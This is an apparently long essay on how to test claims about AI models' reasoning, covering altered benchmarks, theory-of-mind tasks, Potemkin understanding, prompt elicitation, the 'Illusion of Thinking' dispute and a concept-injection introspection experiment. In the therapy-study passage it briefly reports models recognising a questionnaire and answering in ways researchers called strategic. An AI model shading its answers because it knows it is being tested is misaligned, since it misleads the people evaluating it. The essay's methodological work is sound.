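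*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) reports an even steeper fall on puzzles much like the digit matrices. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 86.6% on the usual version to 17.0%, close to guessing, on a harder one. But the harder version had longer inputs, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the puzzle showed. We can't tell from the total drop which of these changes o3-mini couldn't handle, or whether people could have handled all three together.

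### What Sam believes about the bag

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. Psychologists test it in children with stories like this one. A bag contains popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. What does Sam think is in it? Most children under four say popcorn, because they know that is what the bag contains.

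In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that a late version of GPT-3 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, published slightly altered versions that the model failed. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read and when she had filled the bag herself.

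Ullman's examples are strong evidence against the general claim, because a model that tracks what Sam can see should answer differently when she can see the popcorn. But he gave them only to the model, and some people would presumably also skim past the word "transparent" in a story that then dwells on the label.

Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, has much better controls. Each of the 40 tasks comes with three variants in which the character isn't mistaken, for example because the bag is open or the label is correct. The original story and its three variants each have a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model passes a task only if it gets all eight stories right. The version of GPT-3 that had scored 93% solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

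The scoring accounts for part of that fall. A model that gets each of a task's eight stories right 82% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only about 20% of the tasks (0.82⁸). GPT-4's 75% would correspond to about 96% per story. The comparison with six-year-olds is also loose, because the children in the earlier studies were not scored this way.

James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to 1,907 people and several models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at spotting a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 appeared to beat people at this. The researchers then changed some stories so that the speaker probably did know. Llama 2 still answered that the speaker hadn't known, which had been the right answer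 in every original story, so its high score was weak evidence that it could spot a faux pas. GPT-4 had declined to commit itself on the original stories, but when asked only which was more likely, it nearly always chose correctly, which suggests that its low score had understated its ability.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers usually ask a pupil to define a concept and give a few examples, then assume the pupil can use it in other ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this works for people but may fail for models.

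We can treat a person's grasp of a concept as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for every case the concept might apply to. Only one list is correct, and the wrong lists people hold are a small fraction of all possible lists. A short test is good enough for people if anyone who answers every question correctly must hold the correct list. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such test a keystone set.

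Suppose pupils misunderstand "prime number" in only two ways. Some think it means "odd number", and others think 1 is prime. Asking whether 1, 2 and 9 are prime catches both groups. Now imagine a system that identifies primes correctly, except that it rejects every number ending in 7. It answers all three questions correctly, then says 17 isn't prime. No pupil makes that mistake, so nobody designed the test to catch it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

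Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly, scaling the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then answered correctly when asked whether the word rhymed.

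The rate of 0.55 sounds worse than it is because it is scaled so that 1 means chance. Chance on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong and 72.5% were right. That is poor for a model that has just given a correct definition, but it still shows some understanding of the concept.

The argument also needs evidence about people, because the rates cover only models. If a definition is a keystone for people, those who can define a concept should apply it almost without error. Many teachers would doubt that, since students also recite definitions they can't use. Giving the same tasks to students who had defined the concepts correctly would show how much of the 0.55 rate is specific to models.

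Some of the errors may have causes other than a strange concept. Models process written fragments of words instead of sounds, so a failed rhyme could come from not knowing how a word is pronounced. That can't fully explain the error in GPT-4o's poem, because the model recognised afterwards that the word didn't rhyme. It had the knowledge but didn't use it while writing. Having the model check its own draft might be enough to fix this kind of error.

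An exam can certify people because of the kinds of mistakes people make, and models may make different ones. Anyone who uses a medical exam to certify a model has to show that a model that passes also does well on the cases the exam leaves out. This holds whatever the rates are, and it applies to newer models as well as these older ones.

### Rankings, reversed and unspoken

Animal researchers have long seen subjects succeed for unexpected reasons. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) propose five principles from this field for testing models. Four, including varying the materials, closely match principles on Melanie Mitchell's list. The other is to separate claims about behaviour from claims about its causes.

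Experiments with animals show why varied materials matter. In a study from the 1960s, chimpanzees saw a picture and then chose the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular sets of pictures and no general rule about matching. Pigeons on a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were up to 768.

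The word "functional" is useful for claims about behaviour. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because it works as teaching whether or not the adults have any idea what the pups know. Rane and colleagues similarly suggest saying that a model that passes the false-belief tasks has "functional theory of mind" until someone finds out how it passes them.

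The case study in *Position* tests transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o read a list of such pairs and then compared two items from it. In some versions the items were animals in their true order of size. In others they were random strings of characters, or animals in reverse order, so that the prompt contradicted common knowledge.

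The last version had no list and no word for "bigger". GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. The seven words had a hidden order, and GPT-4o practised each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times. Then it had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth.

| Version | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in true order | 97% |
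| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Word pairs learned by trial and error | 40% |

The random strings make the result for the reversed animals much easier to interpret. The score fell 5 points when meaningless names replaced familiar ones, and another 14 when the list contradicted what GPT-4o had learned about animals. Most of the loss therefore came from that conflict and not from the novelty of the list.

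The 40% is around chance, and Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no generalisable transitive inference, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. The last version removed the list, the word for the relation and any sign that the words had an order, and required GPT-4o to combine what it had learned over 60 trials. A reasonable solver might treat the six pairs as six unrelated facts. Rats and wasps show transitive inference in experiments, which makes the failure interesting, but the study doesn't report how people do on this exact task. An intermediate version could keep the trial and error and add one sentence saying that the words have a fixed order. If GPT-4o then succeeded, it could draw the inference but hadn't treated the words as ordered in the last version.

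### Designing a fair alteration

An assessor who wants to alter a test can avoid most of these disputes by following a few rules:

- **Change one thing at a time.** For o3-mini, that means testing longer inputs, wider values and uncertainty separately before combining them.
- **Check that the right answer is still right.** A supposedly irrelevant detail, such as last month's price, may reasonably affect a solver's answer. People who haven't seen the original should solve the altered items first, and the assessor should drop those on which they disagree.
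- **Check that the model understands the new convention.** Ask for the next letter in the alphabet, and also for the gap between two letters if the task depends on it.
- **Include a change that shouldn't matter.** Random strings did this job for the reversed animals.
- **Match the difficulty.** People should take both versions, and neither version should be so easy or so hard that scores have no room to move. On the hardest letter strings people scored 26%, so a small drop there would mean little.
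- **Say beforehand what drop would count.**

For the last two rules, the useful figure is the excess drop:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

This is 33.3 − (−5.6) = 38.9 points for GPT-4 and the moved blank, and 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 points for the matrices with symbols.

In the original test with invented medicines, an enzyme breaks down the second medicine, so blocking the enzyme raises the medicine's level in the blood. The test can be altered by making the patient an imaginary animal in which the same enzyme releases the medicine from a store in the liver, so blocking the enzyme lowers the level. Both versions require the solver to follow a described chain of causes, but the habit of associating "blocked enzyme" with "rises" helps only in the original. A third version uses an imaginary animal but keeps the enzyme's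 ordinary role, to show how much the strange setting alone lowers performance.

With 200 answers from the model and 200 from medical students on each version, and scores around 85%, the margin of error on the excess drop is about plus or minus 10 points. The assessor could decide in advance to treat an excess drop below 10 points as no evidence that the model relies on the habit, one above 25 as good evidence that it does, and anything in between as a reason to ask more questions. The assessor can also check the wrong answers about the altered enzyme. If the model relies on the habit, nearly all of them should be "rises", while a model that is merely confused should also answer "stays the same" fairly often.

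## Testing claims that a model cannot do something

Failures can also have rival explanations, even when a model does far worse than people on an altered task and seems to lack the required ability. GPT-4's score on problems with shuffled alphabets, for instance, rose from about 22% to 58% once it could run programs.

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The two can differ because every test also makes demands unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, such as following instructions, using the right format and finishing within a length limit. If a model works out 95% of the answers but puts only 60% of those in the required format, and a script marks the rest wrong, it will score 57%. Elicitation is the choice of prompt, tools and settings used to bring out what a model can do, and good elicitation removes obstacles like this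 one.

How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often a model with the ability would fail in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a model without it would get a test question wrong 99% of the time. If the question is clear and a model with the ability would miss it only 5% of the time, a wrong answer should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. If the question is unclear and a model with the ability would miss it 70% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41%.

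### Nonsense questions

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist described absurd questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 in 2022. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He argued that GPT-3 impresses people because they ask it easy questions whose answers are already in public texts.

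Around the same time, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published conversations with the company's model LaMDA that left a far more favourable impression. LaMDA seemed to follow what the characters in a short story felt about one another. The two men interviewed different models, but they also asked different kinds of questions. Hofstadter's questions assumed that an absurd event had happened and asked only for a detail about it, so GPT-3 may have been playing along.

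The user rictic tested this in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A new prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. According to rictic, GPT-3 could then often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. Willison (2022) reprinted the prompt in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*.

Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only telling ordinary questions from unusual ones. He allowed a third answer, "I don't know", added three worked examples to the prompt, and published every question he ran with it. GPT-3 said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother but answered "Yo be real", the reply meant for nonsense questions, when asked the name of his pet lobster. It was right to treat these differently. But it also answered "Yo be real" when asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot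 dog stand, an odd but sensible question, and said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, though someone surely does. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on this small sample but wasn't reliable.

The results also depended on the settings. In the comments on rictic's post, one user reported that GPT-3 had labeled a question about President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another user ran the same prompt and got names, though apparently the wrong ones. When that user had the software generate 20 answers and keep the most likely one, GPT-3 more often replied that there was no record of what was asked about.

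Another comment defended Hofstadter. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader needs strong evidence to conclude that a question is nonsense. The prompt removes most of that difficulty by warning that some questions may be nonsense. The commenter guessed that this warning raises the probability of nonsense from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3. To go from 1 in 3 to 80% sure, a reader needs evidence that is 8 times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the evidence has to be about 40,000 times more likely. A superficial cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in one sentence, might supply the factor of 8 but is very unlikely to supply the factor of 40,000.

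This objection is a good reason not to treat rictic's result as proof that GPT-3 understood bridges and countries. But Hofstadter's conclusion that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes" still doesn't follow, because a model with concepts could have given the same answers if it was continuing a silly quiz. Commenters also point out that if he asked everything in one session, each absurd answer became part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue.

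To make the prompt fairer, the assessor would tell the model that a few questions may rest on a mistake and ask it to name any mistake it finds. The assessor would also mix the nonsense questions with an equal number of strange but sensible ones. A model that rejects 90% of the nonsense and 5% of the sensible questions can tell them apart, but if it rejects 60% of the sensible questions, it is mostly reacting to strangeness.

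### Does the model mirror its interviewer?

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared these interviews and put Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 with and without permission to answer "Nonsense". He suggested that what looks like a model's intelligence may be a reflection of the interviewer's, in which case an interview would be better evidence about the interviewer than about the model.

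An interviewer's expectations change the text itself, whereas two people looking at an inkblot see the same ink. An unbiased outsider who reads both transcripts will therefore still find one model clever and the other foolish. Agüera y Arcas, who viewed LaMDA favourably, had noticed something similar. A comment on rictic's post quotes him as calling LaMDA's replies "bullshitting", because Google had told the model to be sensible and specific without saying what about.

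An assessor could test the mirror hypothesis by opening 100 conversations with silly questions and 100 with serious ones, then ending all 200 with the same ten factual questions. If the model does much worse after a silly opening, the interviewer's tone is part of what the test measures. If it does equally well after both, the hypothesis can't explain why Hofstadter and Agüera y Arcas disagreed. Even if the effect is strong, the hypothesis can't explain a correct answer that the interviewer didn't know and couldn't have hinted at.

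### Running the failed prompts again

Marcus and Davis's essay on GPT-3 gave one continuation for each prompt. Their full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), is more informative. It lists 157 runs, of which they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the prompts on a game powered by a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it handled well.

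GPT-3 was tested on most prompts at two temperature settings. At temperature 0, the model always gives the continuation it rates as most probable, while at a higher temperature it picks more randomly. In the well-known story about someone who drinks cranberry juice mixed with grape juice, the drinker died at temperature 0, so that ending wasn't a rare random result. At the same setting, the drinker went to hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. The continuations for grape juice and bleach were similar, which supports Marcus and Davis's reading of the story. But at the higher temperature, a drink with bleach in it "tastes OK", and the drinker of grape juice is unharmed. A description of GPT-3 based on only one setting would therefore have depended on which setting was used.

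In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried some of the failed prompts on an improved GPT-3, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts from the essay. He also reworded some older prompts that Marcus had used on GPT-2. The newer model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would have counted as an error. Alexander thought it was sensible, because Americans rarely boast to each other about speaking English. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model wrote "English".

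Davis and Marcus replied that Alexander could detect improvement but not decline, because he tested only prompts on which GPT-3 had failed. Suppose the new version was no better than the old one, and each had a 50% chance of succeeding on any of the six failed prompts when run again. The new version would then succeed on at least four of them about 34% of the time.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 examples on the improved version of GPT-3 and judged 50% of the answers successful, compared with 45% in 2020. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the improved version answered five. Davis and Marcus acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer, but called the overall improvement slight.

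The totals can't settle that, because with so few examples the margin of error on the 5-point rise is roughly 13 points either way. The graders on both sides of this dispute had also taken a public position, and they could see which model had written each answer. Blind grading with an agreed guide would have been more convincing than either score.

Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. He claimed that most of the particular mistakes people point out will soon disappear, which is compatible with Marcus's claim. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post. The prompts had been online for years, so they may have been in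 its training data. A commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence that it wasn't recalling memorized answers.

### Can a failure show that knowledge is absent?

Branwen concluded from cases like these that sampling a model's answers can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. He thought the test should be "whether any prompt works", rather than whether a particular one does. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but will rarely ace by accident. People also give absurd answers to surveys, with some reporting that they have had a fatal heart attack, but nobody concludes from this that people can't reason.

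A success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one, but the difference is smaller than it may seem. A success can mislead, since the model may have recalled the answer, used a shortcut or guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Repeated failures can also be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose each reasonable prompt has a 20% chance of bringing out an ability the model has, independently of the others. Then 20 prompts would all fail only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). But if each prompt has only a 1% chance, all 20 would fail about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), even though the model has the ability. Failures on 20 versions of the same wording are also much weaker evidence than failures on 20 different approaches.

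Branwen himself gave an example of better evidence that a model lacks an ability. He tested GPT-3 on parity, a task whose answer is always 0 or 1, and looked at the probability it gave each answer, not just the answer it produced. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added. If GPT-3 had been learning the rule but expressing it badly, the probability of the right answer should have risen at least a little.

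### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) to have found a limit that better prompts would not remove. They tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They avoided the usual mathematics tests because of contamination. People did better on the 2025 edition of one competition than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems.

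Instead they used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
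- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. Models from Anthropic and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, and the researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

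Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. He points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, as it did in those tests. The researchers were plainly wrong to score models as failing these unsolvable puzzles, and those items should be dropped. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he quotes no answer in which a model did so.

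He also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, while the simulator accepted any solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so a model that followed the prompt was working on a harder problem than the one being scored.

The argument about output length is weaker. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column gives the chance of a perfect answer for a hypothetical model that knows the method but gets an average of one move in 1,000 wrong.

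| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

In an earlier version of his reply, Lawsen assumed that models write out the list of moves again at every step. If they did, they would run out of space at six or seven disks, close to where many of them failed. Commenters objected that the models don't repeat the list, and Lawsen corrected the calculation, which raised the limit to about 12 disks. Most models had collapsed before nine disks, where a full answer would have needed only about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit doesn't explain the collapse.

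Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models chose to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". We can't tell from one such sentence how often this happens, but we could from the simulator's records. If a model stopped to keep its answer short, its moves should be correct up to that point, whereas if it lost track, it should have made an illegal move somewhere in the middle. Telling the model to write out every move, however long the list, should help only in the first case.

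Lawsen also retested several models by asking for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could produce the method without writing out 32,767 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so they may have recalled the program. A better retest would be to give the models a randomly chosen legal position from the middle of the puzzle and ask only for the next move. That requires the method but very little writing, and textbooks don't directly supply the answer.

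The finding that an explicit algorithm didn't help is more consistent with both sides' views than either side admits. If a model fails even when given the algorithm, finding it wasn't the only obstacle, and executing it without error was probably another. That limitation matters to anyone who needs a model to carry out a thousand steps correctly without tools. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't reason, since people working without pen and paper would also lose track. The study gives no human scores for comparison, and its results don't describe later systems. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which passed Lean's check, is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general can't reason at length.

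### Which model, and in which mode?

Even a well-designed test shows only what one version of a model failed to do. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman (2026) relays an experiment with OpenAI's o1. A user proposed a chess variant in which knights and bishops swap both their starting places and their moves. This is ordinary chess with two pieces renamed, but o1 praised its "fresh layer of complexity". A reader of the post replied that a newer OpenAI model had identified the trick immediately. Another found that Google's Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but identified its mistake in the mode that reasons first. That reader also warned that the puzzle was now on the internet, where a model could find the solution.

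Gelman observes that developers sometimes claim an ability too early and that a later model then has it. The later success doesn't make the earlier claim true. o1 did fail, but by January 2026 its failure was no longer a good reason to say that "chatbots" couldn't see through the renaming.

Headlines often obscure this difference. On 4 June 2026, TechRadar published Allan's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, with an alternative headline about "top AI models". In the Stroop test, people see the names of colours printed in the wrong colours, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Most find this hard because they read the word automatically.

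Neither headline names a model version. "ChatGPT" is a product, and OpenAI replaces the model behind it several times a year, while a psychology study can take a year or more from first test to publication. "Top AI models" may therefore mean the top models at the time of testing. Readers who repeat the claim as a fact about current AI without checking the versions and dates in the study risk judging new models by the results of old ones.

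Readers should also look for a control condition. A model shown the words as an image may misread the colours or lose its place in a long list, even if it has no trouble ignoring the words. Replacing the words with coloured crosses would separate these causes. If the model also fails on the crosses, the problem isn't a failure to ignore the words. People need to take both versions too, because they are known to do worse on the Stroop test when the word and the ink colour conflict.

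### When to stop trying

Not every failure can be blamed on the test. In *GPT-3* (2020), a post on how prompts affect the quality of stories, Arram Sabeti wrote that if GPT-3 fails, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Taken literally, this means that no result could count against a claim of ability, because someone can always propose another prompt. Eventually one will succeed, perhaps by luck or because it contains the answer.

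If a tester tries many prompts and reports only the best result, guessing can look like an ability that careful elicitation uncovered. On 30 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least 20 right. If the tester tries 20 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, the chance that at least one prompt produces 20 or more correct answers is about 64%.

Suppose a model gets about half the questions right in the test with invented medicines, and its developer blames the wording. The two sides can agree on a stopping rule before anyone tries again:

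1. **Fix the budget.** For example, two testers get two days and 20 substantially different prompts.
2. **Choose the prompt on practice questions.** The score comes from 200 new questions, which the testers haven't seen.
3. **Name the conditions.** The record states the model version, the reasoning mode, the tools and the length limit, which must leave room for a complete answer.
4. **Give everyone the same help.** Each system gets the same budget instead of the same words, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. People get the same explanations and worked examples, and may take notes if the model can write out its steps.
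5. **Keep the answer out of the prompt.** The testers check every hint on questions with opposite answers.

The hint "Remember that a blocked enzyme makes a medicine build up" would raise the model's score on questions where the answer is "rises" and lower it on questions where the blocked enzyme has nothing to do with the second medicine. The hint "Check which enzyme breaks down the second medicine" could help on both kinds of question. But it also gives the model one step of the reasoning, so if the testers use it, they should change the claim to "can work out the interaction when told what to check".

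If the best prompt still fails, the assessor should report that the model did not show the ability within this budget and under these conditions. The developer can ask for a retest with a new method or model, but can't keep claiming the ability in the meantime. Success on the new questions would mean that the elicitation caused the original failure, and the sceptics would have to accept that.

The effort put into testing should depend on how much harm missing an ability could do. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model can reasonably stop after two days, because its doctors won't spend a week on the wording of each question. A company checking whether its model can break into computer networks needs far more time and more skilled testers.

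## Checking how the model reached its answer

The easiest way to investigate how a model reached an answer is to ask it. The model that advised against taking two medicines together, for example, gave a reason for its advice. But that reason is also text the model generated, possibly without any access to the process that led to the answer, so it doesn't rule out a lucky guess.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

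ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, such as 2 for red, 5 for grey and 7 for orange.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave 480 test grids to three models and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The group sorted the rules into three classes. Intended rules capture the concept the puzzle was about, "correct-unintended" rules fit the examples but miss the concept, and incorrect rules don't fit the examples.

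In one puzzle, colours are coded as digits and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, but its rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule happens to work on the examples, but it fails on a row of orange, red and grey (7, 2, 5), where the middle colour is red and the rule gives grey. Someone who saw only the correct grid would have credited Claude with the concept of a middle.

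The table shows how often each solver's grids were right, and which rules accompanied the right ones. The models could run programs.

| | Grids right | Intended rule | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

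Mitchell summarises this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as about 70% intended rules for models and about 90% for people. The 90% leaves out the human rules that nobody could classify. Counting them would put people anywhere from 74%, level with o3 and Gemini, if none were intended, to about 93% if all were. The true figure is probably nearer 93%, since an online participant who has just solved a puzzle may not bother to describe the solution fully, but the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

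Another difference is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits, so people could not have sorted the colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use similar shortcuts. They reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whether or not people would use the shortcuts too. That seems right, because more than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the concept.

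When the models received pictures instead, grid accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule, rather than overstating it. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini got 5.8% right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong, so their answers could be wrong even when they had found the rule.

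All this assumes the stated rule is the one the model used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid the model had produced. With digits, 92% to 98% of the rules matched, but a rule invented afterwards to fit the grid would match too. A stronger check is to use the rule to predict the model's answers to new puzzles. If Claude answers "grey" to orange, red and grey, it probably uses its strange rule. If it answers "red", it used a better method and described it badly.

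Newer models can state rules precisely and still fail to follow them. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use each puzzle's rule in five ways: writing it as a program, judging whether examples follow it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a result. The three models that did best on ordinary puzzles solved 84% to 89% of them, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, depending on the model. Part of that drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one, an effect that also lowered scores when Kosinski required eight correct stories for each task.

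Beger, Yi and Mitchell also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but got one of the other tasks wrong. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program 79% of the time. They see this as a form of Potemkin understanding, but the percentage isn't very informative, because a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. (The other 21% can arise because a program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, so it could still be slightly wrong.) The finding that newer models still make such mistakes is more useful. However, the model did each task in a new conversation, so it couldn't consult the program it had written.

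### Chatbots as patients

People are most tempted to read too much into a model's output when the model describes itself. In late 2025, Afshin Khadangi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published *When AI Takes the Couch*, a study that treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. They asked the models about their early years and fears, as a therapist would, and then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. Grok and especially Gemini described their training as a traumatic childhood, with strict parents and abuse by the people who tested them. The researchers argued that these stories were too coherent and stable to be just role-play, though they did not claim that the models experience anything.

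It is hard to think of an answer that would have counted against the researchers' interpretation. A coherent story of trauma supports it, and when ChatGPT and Grok recognised a questionnaire and reported few symptoms, the researchers called those answers strategic. Consistency over time is also weak evidence, because an actor can stay in character for weeks, and the training text contains many therapy sessions and stories about mistreated machines.

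With a sham control, the study's results could count against its claim. A developer could interview a model that no tester has tried to provoke. If that model also describes abuse by testers, the story comes from the questions and the training text. If it doesn't, but otherwise similar models that went through such testing do, the difference would need an explanation.

The Rorschach test has the same difficulty. Csigó and Cserey showed the ten cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* (2026) and coded the answers with Exner's system. Seven of GPT-4o's 15 responses described people in motion, compared with 1 of Gemini's 20. Grok's output compared one card to the paint-and-fold pictures "we did in school".

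Csigó and Cserey reject the idea that the answers reveal an "inner world", and attribute them to the training data, conversational habits and the companies' safety policies. But to show even that the three models respond differently, they needed to compare repeated runs of each model. They gave the test to each model once, so GPT-4o's answers might vary as much from one day to another as they differed from Gemini's. They also coded the answers together, without checking whether separate coders would agree. Grok and Gemini received an extra instruction to respond "as a human test-taker", which strongly encourages answers about human experiences such as school.

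Ten fresh runs per model with the same prompt would show whether the differences are stable. New inkblots would also help, since GPT-4o recognised the test and people have been publishing typical answers to the originals for a century. The most revealing control might be to ask about "card III" without attaching a picture. If the model still describes the usual two figures, it can give that answer without seeing the inkblot.

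### Planting a thought

These interviews have no answer key, because nobody knows what state the model is in. Researchers can make one by changing the state themselves.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, that adds a known pattern to these numbers and asks the model whether it notices:

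1. Record the activations when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and does so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the pattern at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. On control trials, add nothing.
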